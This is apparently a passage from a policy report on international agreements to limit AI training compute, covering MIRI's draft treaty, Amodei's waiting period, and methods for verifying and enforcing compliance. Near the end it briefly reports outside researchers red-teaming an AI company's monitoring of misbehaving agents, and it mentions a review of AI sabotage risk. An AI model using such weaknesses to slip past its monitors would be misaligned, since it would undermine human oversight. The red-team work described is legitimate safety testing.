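Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Private owners could keep their chips and still run existing models on them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At that price, the thousand chips that can reach 10^24 FLOP in a month would have cost about $31 million, which plenty of companies could afford. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take two years to reach the limit, not the five given above, because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic. They also say that groups of fewer than about 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, so setting the limit much lower would be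 hard.

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or cut the computing it needs
- ways to train models across scattered computers or to evade the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

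Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or modelling the climate, would remain legal. The technical body could also allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as safety tests, medicine and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected. These exceptions would let more useful work continue but would also cause many of the agreement's disputes. A company might argue that its drug-discovery model had to be able to read the scientific literature, plan experiments and write software, but a model with those abilities would be close to a general-purpose one.

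Scher and colleagues admit that under the agreement the world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak secrets. Governments could also abuse their control over chips and their power to track researchers, though Scher and colleagues think whoever built superintelligence first would be a greater threat to freedom. They call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and building up to the full treaty in stages.

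They think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify these costs. A reader can accept that figure and still doubt that a halt should last for decades. Scher and colleagues say that a halt of only five years might substantially reduce the risk. But they want an agreement that can last much longer, because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe, and they would lift the restrictions only after researchers had years of success with alignment problems.

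In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues assumed that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on preventing new training. They warned that once models could help substantially, governments would also have to control how people used them, which would require more invasive checks. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. The 2025 assumption is now out of date, and an agreement written today would probably have to restrict some uses of the models that companies already have.

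### How long would a fixed limit last?

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would not keep AI at one level of ability, because training methods keep improving. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run at the limit could produce a model that would take 27 times as much compute to train today, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. To keep capabilities where they were, the agency would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

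The chip limit would weaken too. Sixteen unmonitored chips could do in 67 days what had taken five years, and the agency would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to less than one to restore the original protection. Enforcing that limit would require monitoring ordinary people's homes and offices. This is the strongest argument for MIRI's restrictions on research, because without them its chip limit would soon offer little protection.

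The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. The threefold figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, who studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year. In December 2025 Aaron Scher, lead author of MIRI's draft, looked at newer models and included the gains from post-training. He estimated a rate between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, but cautioned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

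| Estimate | Gain in one year | Gain in three years | Time until a 10^24 run matches today's 3.5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho and colleagues, low | 1.8 times | 6 times | 10 years |
| Anson Ho and colleagues, middle | About 3 times | 27 times | 5 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 64 times | 4 years |
| Anson Ho and colleagues, high | 5.3 times | About 150 times | 3½ years |
| Aaron Scher, low | 16 times | About 4,100 times | 2 years |
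| Aaron Scher, high | 60 times | 216,000 times | 17 months |

These rates come from a period when companies could research freely and test their ideas in ever larger training runs. A cap would rule out the large runs, which might slow the rates considerably. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology repeated some of the main innovations in small experiments and could explain less than a tenfold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that others had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They concluded that most of the improvement appears only in large models. If so, a low cap would stay effective for longer than the table suggests.

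Scher's high figures may also overstate what developers could do under a cap, because small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones. But researchers sometimes make sudden leaps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

Whatever the true rate, an agreement would need a quick way to change its numerical limits. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. The tighter limit would then lapse unless the United States and China both approved it.

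### Amodei's speed limit on automated research

Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to improve the next. They could still build larger models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the delay would give researchers time to test the new model and improve security.

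He compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. If every generation needs help from the one before, a wait of 90 days allows at most four generations a year, and 60 days allows six. Anthropic's current 14 days would allow 26. Training time would reduce these numbers. But the wait would not limit how much better each generation could be.

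The rule also needs to define what counts as a new frontier model. A company might release a series of small updates and claim that none was a significant advance. A strict definition would start a new wait after every minor improvement, and companies would object that they could never use their best tools.

Exempting safety work creates another gap. Amodei wants narrow exceptions for safety and alignment tests, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026). Anthropic's 14-day rule also exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides which work qualifies. This is a good objection because the same improvement can make a model both safer and more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. The law could let the embedded evaluators decide instead, if they could see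 what each model was working on.

Some politicians want to ban self-improving AI altogether. Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban in September, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). A ban avoids the argument about how long to wait, but its drafters still have to decide how much help from AI is too much. Programmers at AI companies now use AI for most of their code, so a rule against all such help would slow development far more than a waiting period. A company might escape a rule against full automation by keeping one employee to approve each step.

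Amodei's fifth principle is a conditional limit that ties the pace of development to progress in safeguards. Together with the waiting period, it would give the American government considerable control over that pace without a fixed cap on computing power.

His plan differs most from MIRI's in its treatment of China. MIRI would make China a founding member with a veto. Amodei also wants talks with Beijing, but his programme for Congress relies on export controls. To tighten them, he asked for the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act, The National reports. Congress could do this without waiting for a treaty, but export controls give Chinese companies no reason to observe a waiting period of their own.

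thezvi replied that Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is an argument against stopping alone, and asked him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. MIRI's draft describes just such a pause. Amodei's other reasons for rejecting a halt would still apply, but thezvi complained that he does not explain why he believes developers can build AI safely. Anyone who shares Amodei's confidence will find a speed limit sufficient, and anyone who doesn't will want something closer to the MIRI draft.

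### Is computing power a good measure of danger?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. She wrote that the relationship between computing power and danger is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small models often outperform larger ones. A model can also become more capable after training by spending more time on each problem, and a limit on training compute does not count that computation.

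Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds the same year for a narrower purpose, picking out models that deserve a closer look. They thought training compute was the best available measure for this because regulators can measure it early and cheaply, but they did not think it should be the only basis for deciding what a developer must do next. Their argument supports the conditional treaty, where crossing the threshold leads to an audit, better than it supports MIRI's outright ban.

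Scher and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly if anyone could predict them. They also combine their cap with controls on chips and research to cover some of what it misses. A cap meant to prevent an irreversible disaster can be useful even though it stops many harmless models. Those mistakes are much harder to accept for someone who thinks disaster is unlikely.

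Developers would also try to get as much as possible out of the permitted amount. After the Washington treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, navies built many ships right up to that size and fitted as much as they could into each. AI companies under a cap would similarly put their best engineers to work on efficiency, unless the agreement also restricted that research.

### Would AI leap ahead when the limit ended?

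Another objection is that a cap on training would leave developers with a growing stock of chips and ideas that they could use all at once when the cap ended. Suppose a cap lasts three years, the number of chips doubles every year, and training methods become three times as efficient each year. Developers would then have eight times as many chips and methods 27 times as efficient, so a training run of a given length could do the equivalent of 216 times as much computation as before the cap. People would have no experience with models of intermediate capability.

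Without a cap, developers would probably have reached the same point at least as soon, because they would have had more reason to buy chips and more large runs to learn from. The objection is therefore about how suddenly the change would come. Whether the extra time makes up for the suddenness depends on what researchers can do with it. A long halt could bring back the problem Amodei saw with slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

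MIRI's draft is meant to prevent the build-up. The Executive Council could limit annual production of AI chips, allowing for replacements and modest growth, and the research ban would slow the improvement in methods. If both worked perfectly, the 216 in the example would fall to about 1.

Existing chips would keep running older models. If a government abandoned the agreement after three years of secret research, 100,000 chips that would now take 100 days to train the Canadian company's model might do it in less than four. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that this would give up too many of AI's benefits and that inspectors could probably track the chips instead.

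Governments could also raise the cap gradually, for example by multiplying it by ten once a year if the models at each level had passed their tests. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the Canadian company's run would become legal after the third increase. If training methods were still improving threefold a year, though, each tenfold increase would have the effect of a thirtyfold one, so governments that wanted a tenfold effect would have to multiply the cap by only a little more than three each year.

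## How could compliance be verified?

Whatever limit governments chose, each of them would want to know whether the others were keeping to it. Suppose an agreement allows the Canadian company's 100-day run on 100,000 chips, on condition that it trains only the model it has described. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

- The company's report of the run is true.
- The model in the report obeys the rules.
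- The company's chips did no other large job on the side.
- Nobody in Canada has a large data centre that the inspectors don't know about.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make this division in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American think tank RAND, published before formal peer review. They point out that a cheat would choose whichever check was easiest to beat. Perfect monitoring of known data centres would achieve little if a government could easily build a secret one.

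Much of this research builds on a scheme proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they were processing. Developers would keep enough records to show inspectors how their training had produced those weights, and governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly collect a large number. The scheme would not monitor consumers' computers.

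Inspectors also have to protect secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, says that ideal verification would show one side that the other is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. The available methods differ considerably in how close they come to this ideal.

| Method | What it can show | Access needed | Ready today? | Secrets at risk |
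|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Who received new chips | Chipmakers' and sellers' accounts | Partly | Customers and order sizes |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | None | Yes, for large sites | Location and size of sites |
| Electricity records | Which sites use a lot of power day and night | Power companies' data | Yes, for large sites | Customers' power use |
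| On-site inspection | That declared chips are present, or switched off | Entry to the building | Only in other fields, such as nuclear power | Layout and equipment |
| Security features inside chips | Which programs the chips ran | Chip designers' help, perhaps new chips | Early versions with weak security | Weights, code and data |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether activity matches the reports | Installation in the data centre | Mostly designs | Traffic between chips |
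| Re-running samples of training | That training records are true | Snapshots, code and data | Research stage | Nearly everything about the model |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false reports | Staff who can speak safely | Yes | Whatever the staff know |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | No consent | Yes | Whatever the spies can get |

### Following the chips

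Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through a few factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Inspectors at these factories could record each chip in a register and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. They could later pick chips from the register at random and ask the owners to show them. Baker and colleagues suggest that people who own only a few chips could be exempt.

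Researchers can already do part of this from public sources. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. A single owner with all of these chips in one place could train the Canadian company's model in about ten days. The chips are more likely to be scattered among many owners, but sales records can't confirm this.

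A register of new chips would provide little information about old ones, so an agreement would have to begin with countries declaring the chips they already own. China would also have to open its chip factories to inspectors. A register would be one of the easier measures to ask for because the information, though commercially sensitive, would not help a rival build a better model. Its main weakness is that inspectors may know who bought a chip but not where it is or what it is being used for.

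### Finding data centres

A power company would almost certainly notice a large AI data centre, but a small one would look like any other customer. A data centre needs about 1.4 kW for each H100 chip, including the cooling and other equipment. The Canadian company's 100,000 chips would draw about 140 MW day and night, as much as a small city. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored would draw about 22 kW, roughly as much as the most powerful home chargers for electric cars.

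Data centres stand out in satellite images mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100 chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need large cooling towers or similar machinery. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them would look unusual beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

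The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 MW (very roughly 10,000 H100s) and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their detection limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records are also of limited use for identifying data centres. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, according to a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and inspectors could plausibly visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW, but millions of ordinary businesses use about that much too. Even a large, steady load could belong to an aluminium smelter or a bitcoin mine. The American government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

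All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that tried might hide 10,000, and they cannot completely rule out 100,000, though hiding that many would be difficult.

The detection limit matters much more for agreements with low compute caps. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take nearly three years to train the Canadian company's model, but only three days to reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. Governments could therefore check a high cap fairly well from outside, but to check a low one they would need to get inside buildings or track almost every chip.

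### What can inspectors see inside?

Inspectors who enter a data centre can count the chips, compare them with the register and check whether anyone has opened or moved them. They can also use cameras and seals to monitor the chips between visits, as is done in nuclear plants. But they cannot tell what a working chip is computing by looking at it.

It is much easier to check that a chip is idle than to check what it is running, because the power meter shows whether it is in use. Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose that inspectors switch off any chips whose use they cannot verify and keep checking that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider shutting down a whole site a reliable last resort, so they are fairly confident that governments could control the chips they know about. A pause would therefore be easier to verify than pacing, since a data centre under a pacing agreement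 would keep running and inspectors would have to find out what it was running.

Governments may fear that a list of data centres would help an enemy choose targets. But Baker and colleagues consider a data centre's location much less sensitive than the weights and code inside it, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Escorts could accompany the inspectors, as in nuclear arms control.

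### Chips that report on themselves

Many chips already have security features that could help verify compliance. "Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved software, which could keep a record of what the chip does. "Confidential Computing" lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. A company could supply its encrypted model and an inspector an encrypted safety test, and the only output would be a pass or a fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

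A chip could also sign a certificate stating that it had used particular code and data to produce a particular model. In principle this gives inspectors the clearest view of any method, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. A graduate student broke a certified Intel security chip with a laptop, and Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's systems of this kind. A government trying to hide a training run would have far more money than a student, as well as physical access to the chips.

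Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing all 20.2 million of today's frontier chips at that price would cost about $600 billion. Companies replace their chips every few years anyway, so governments could avoid most of this cost if they agreed on better security features well before they needed them.

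Some proposals go further and would make chips stop working without permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates the feasibility of such mechanisms, describes plans that would require several parties to approve a training run with cryptographic keys before it could start. It found that no prototype exists and that designers have not decided what should happen if a key holder fails to respond. States would probably resist this mechanism most, because a government that controlled such keys could also shut down a rival's economy in a crisis.

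### Devices attached to the chips

With separate monitoring devices, inspectors would not have to rely on the chips' own data. A network tap records a sample of the data that passes between chips, and a sensor measures how much power they use. Inspectors would compare this data with the company's reports. Technicians could add some of these devices to existing data centres, which would cost much less than replacing the chips.

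Both governments would have to be sure that the devices did nothing else. A tap could be used to steal a model, and a company could secretly alter a tap and feed it false data. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple designs that both sides have examined and having inspectors take some devices apart at random.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would process the traffic of a whole group of chips in a way both sides could trust. The design is schematic and does not address hidden data centres or which computing jobs should be legal.

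Scher and colleagues would first have inspectors determine whether a group of chips is training a new model or running an existing one, and the traffic between the chips would help. Chips that train a large model together usually exchange much more data than chips that answer users' questions. Several proposals would therefore make the connections between groups of chips too slow for large-scale training. But developers now do a growing share of training by having a model attempt tasks repeatedly and rewarding its successes. Most of that work is running the model, so it looks more like ordinary use.

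### Re-running parts of a training run

A developer can save snapshots of a model's weights at regular intervals during training. An inspector can then take one snapshot, repeat the recorded steps with the recorded data, and see whether the result matches the next snapshot.

The match will rarely be exact because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol that allows for this. It first compares a short digital fingerprint of each record with one the developer made earlier, to check that nobody has changed the record since. It then measures the distance between the recomputed numbers and the recorded ones, relative to their size, and accepts the segment if it is below a set tolerance. Inspectors can check many segments at once because each depends only on its own starting and finishing points.

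Inspectors can repeat a random sample of segments instead of the whole run. If a fraction f of the segments is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 1 per cent false, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding one. With only 0.1 per cent false, the chance falls to about a quarter, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95 per cent. The developer must hand over the fingerprints before it learns which segments the inspectors have chosen, or it could prepare only those.

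If the Canadian company divided its run into 30,000 segments, each would cover about five minutes of work by all 100,000 chips. Re-running 300 of them would take 1 per cent of the original computing, which a separate group of 1,000 chips could do in 100 days. Those chips would cost about $30 million. The company would also have to store 30,000 snapshots, which would take up 60,000 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each. A full record of the training process would take several times as much. Using fewer, longer segments would reduce the storage needed but increase the computing needed for checks.

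A company might also design its code or data to pass the check without having done the work. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries among the open research problems, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also says this method needs more research.

Even perfect records of the declared training run would not show that the chips had done nothing else. Suppose the Canadian company's chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed, but the company reports 35 per cent. It can finish the declared 100-day run in 87.5 days and use the remaining 12.5 days for a secret run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the level at which European law presumes a systemic risk. Every segment of the declared run would still pass inspection. To catch this, inspectors would need to know how fast the declared run should have gone and how much power it should have used. Nobody can yet estimate either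 precisely enough for a rival to rely on the result.

Re-running also exposes more information than any other method, because the inspector's computer needs the model, the code and the data. Baker and colleagues suggest a small data centre that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and run the chips, while the company would control the room, block radio signals and search people on their way out. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools of this kind could make AI agreements credible without forcing companies or states to reveal secrets. That may be right, but nobody has yet tested such tools against a government determined to cheat.

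### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

Large training runs involve many people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner than the technical checks because they need no new technology. An agreement could offer witnesses money, legal protection and a safe place to live.

If each person on a secret project had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a project with 100 people would have a 63 per cent chance of exposure, and one with ten people about 10 per cent. Governments would be better at preventing exposure than these figures suggest, because they can choose loyal people and threaten their families. The Soviet Union hid the size of its biological weapons programme for years, even though many people worked on it.

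Interviews have similar limits. Inspectors can ask several employees about the same project and look for contradictions, but a well-prepared group can agree on a story. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors might help, but warn that governments could abuse them. Employees might also reveal trade secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Intelligence agencies can recruit agents, intercept messages and break into computers without permission. Washington and Beijing would do so whatever an agreement said. MIRI's draft explicitly allows this so that neither country has to rely entirely on the agreement's technical body. But an agency that finds a violation may be unable to prove it without exposing its source, and other governments may suspect that it made the story up. As with nuclear inspections, intelligence is most useful when it helps inspectors decide where to look.

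### How much of this works today?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: on-chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They believe each could eventually catch violations on its own, so a violator would have to evade all six. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that violators could evade the chip features and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. They considered only activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

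In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford group, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that whether governments can agree on AI at all may depend on whether they can check each other's compliance. If so, the state of verification research limits what diplomats can achieve. Today a government could find most large data centres, count their chips with the owner's consent and confirm that the chips were switched off, but it could not yet prove to a rival that 100,000 running chips were training only one permitted model.

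### What does an embedded evaluator do?

People inside an AI company can learn things that counting chips would not reveal, such as whether the company is ignoring its own safety tests. Amodei wants embedded evaluators with employee-like access to check that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace.

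Before this, outside reviewers mostly saw what a company chose to give them. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI in 2025, the non-public evidence was existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. A later review of Anthropic's claims about automated research relied on the company's own tests, its monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An evaluator who works inside the company and has access to its systems can look for documents that nobody thought to offer.

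On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object to these redactions publicly without revealing what they cover.

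METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier will receive less information but, like METR, may publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

These terms came out of a dispute. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. METR responded by asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about what evaluators could not see. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more flexible as they went on.

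UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported in October that OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. OpenAI has also let one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend three weeks trying to get past the monitoring meant to catch misbehaving agents inside the company. METR reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses. The exercise was useful, particularly after the July attack, but it was short and covered only one system.

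### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic has said that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it for money or operations, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though its *Featured Research* says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models. METR can afford to refuse their money because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But it needs the companies' permission to do its work, and they choose who reviews them, so an evaluator that published something very damaging might not be invited back.

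Evaluators also create a security risk. Someone who has seen inside two rival companies could carry secrets from one to the other, so Anthropic withholds its models' architecture and METR keeps its embedded team's work from its other researchers. METR also limits logins to approved devices and lets researchers see only the test records they are authorised for, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Even so, attackers stole one of METR's access keys this year and later probed its systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

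Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where governments place examiners permanently inside large banks because a bank understands its own risks better than outsiders do. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for public authorities that can demand any record and order a bank to change what it is doing. METR has no such powers, and it has access because Anthropic granted it. However, METR can publish its findings, which bank examiners usually have to keep secret.

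Banking also shows that examiners can miss serious problems. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades in 2012 even though dozens of government examiners worked inside the bank. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a whole frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Security companies sell audits, so he has an interest in calling for more of them, but his point about staffing is fair, since the July attack alone produced more than 70,000 messages and files.

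Evaluators could check some promises that no device can, such as Amodei's waiting period. A chip does not reveal whether a new model is helping with research or answering customers, but an evaluator who could read the company's internal logs could find out. Amodei wants a law that would make evaluators compulsory, and such a law could also require them to report serious incidents to the government.

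### Would another government believe them?

If a Chinese non-profit invited in by DeepSeek assured Washington that DeepSeek was complying with an agreement, American officials would ask who paid the evaluators, what the company had withheld from them and whether the police had pressured them. Chinese officials would have similar questions about METR, an American organisation that depends on American companies for access.

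Even if foreign governments trusted METR completely, they would have other reasons for doubt. METR's staff must keep most of the evidence confidential, so those governments would have to accept the staff's conclusions without seeing it. Anthropic does not show METR its models' architecture, which anyone would need to re-run part of their training. An evaluator at Anthropic also knows nothing about secret projects at other companies or in military laboratories.

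A rival would be satisfied only by evidence it can check for itself, such as findings from its own inspectors, data from devices it helped to design, or records it can re-run in a jointly guarded data centre. Embedded evaluators could first help each government confirm that its own companies' reports were true before it passed them on. *How to Catch a GPU* does not cover how the United States and China would then check each other's domestic enforcement. That may be the hardest part, because each would have to let people it regards as spies into its most valuable laboratories.

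### What would still be hard to detect?

Small sites will become a bigger problem as training methods improve. An agreement that starts by monitoring data centres with 100,000 chips may later have to monitor those with 10,000 and then 1,000, which are too small for satellites and electricity records to reveal. Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first at finding hidden chips, but the eight sets of proposals they reviewed focused more on monitoring known ones. Fewer chips would end up in hidden sites if governments tracked new ones well from the beginning, so any delay will make hidden chips harder to find later.

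Developers may also learn to train large models on chips spread across many places. Each site could be too small to attract attention, and inspectors would have to notice that the sites were training the same model. But moving data between sites leaves traces that intelligence agencies might find. Most verification schemes also ignore consumer graphics cards, which are far more numerous than AI chips. These schemes would fail if people could use large networks of such cards to build dangerous models.

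Cheating on this scale matters less if the limit leaves a wide margin below the dangerous level, though nobody knows how wide that margin is. A government that hides 1,000 chips gains little if it needs 100,000 to get a useful lead. In the game described in the first section, cooperation can hold as long as each side catches the other cheating before the cheater benefits.

Research is the hardest thing to check. A small team can work out a better training method with a modest number of chips, or sometimes with only a whiteboard, and can memorise the result. To enforce its research ban, MIRI's draft would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, the methods that work worst on small, loyal groups. Governments could see that researchers had stopped publishing, but not whether the work had ended or continued in private.

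## What would happen if a state or company broke the rules?

An international AI agency could expose a breach, but it would usually depend on governments to punish it. If a company broke the rules, its own government would have to stop it. Only other states can put pressure on a state, and the two that matter most in AI, the United States and China, are also the hardest to punish.

### From a suspicion to a penalty

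MIRI's draft treaty sets out a timetable for enforcement, which Scher and colleagues partly modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention:

1. A government that suspects a breach notifies the accused government, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council. The accused government has to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation is unconvincing, any member can request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council has agreed unanimously, the accused government must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials can search people and vehicles leaving the site.
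3. Inspectors whom both governments have approved report what they find, and the Council decides whether there was a violation.
4. The Council can demand closer monitoring, tighter restrictions or the surrender of chips. The technical body can pause a run it is already monitoring without waiting for this decision.
5. If the violation continues, the Council can call for sanctions. As a last resort it can recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes.

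This is fast for diplomacy but may be too slow to enforce a low compute cap. The Canadian company's 100,000 chips could pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, long before Canada had to acknowledge a complaint. Inspectors would need to be in the building already to prevent that. They would have much more time to interrupt the full 100-day run.

The early steps also protect sites that follow the rules. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules. If their tests catch 99 per cent of violations but wrongly flag 1 per cent of compliant sites, they will get about 11 alarms, ten of them false. A government that launched a cyberattack at every alarm would mostly hit compliant sites.

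The unanimous vote is the draft's weak point because the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites and presumably a finding against themselves. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by giving both countries all the technical body's information. Any member with credible evidence could also take protective action on its own, which the Council would review afterwards. But if the United States attacked a Chinese data centre, it could probably veto a finding that it had gone too far. Enforcement between these two countries would therefore depend more on threats than on the draft's procedures.

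### When a company breaks the rules

Suppose the Canadian company secretly trains a larger model than its permit allows. The agency would tell Canada, whose regulator would order the company to stop. If the company refused, the government could get a court order, cut off the power or seize the chips. Belfield suggests regulators halt training runs that break set standards, such as the duty to report runs in advance. They could then punish the laboratory and the data centre according to each one's share of the blame, and stop the company from collecting that many chips again.

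Fines alone might not deter a large company. If a company would gain $10 billion by breaking a rule, has an even chance of getting caught, and keeps the gain either way, the fine has to exceed $20 billion to deter it. European law generally caps fines on large developers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. A regulator could deter companies more effectively by making them delete the illegal model, as long as nobody had already copied it.

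The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would require every member to have an agency that could punish banned research severely enough to deter it. As a precedent, they cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed fines and prison for disclosing nuclear secrets. They also foresee a company in one country hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part of the work done in its own country.

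If Canada stopped the run and reported it, other countries would have little reason to punish Canada. If Canada hid the run or protected the company, Canada itself would be in breach. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) warns that governments may be lenient towards companies they consider important to national security, and that it may be harder to get governments to regulate AI they build themselves.

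### What can the Security Council order?

If Canada refused to act, other countries could take the matter to the UN Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, once the Council decides that a situation threatens international peace, it can order every UN member to cut off trade, payments, transport or communications with a country. It can also authorise military force if such measures would not be enough. It could, for example, ban chip sales to Canada or order Canada to shut down a data centre. The Council has no army or customs service, so governments would have to carry out its orders.

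Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions or the use of force. A country must abstain from Council votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute in which it is involved, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The United States or China could therefore veto a penalty for its own breach or an ally's. A veto can also end monitoring. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, so the panel shut down although the sanctions remained.

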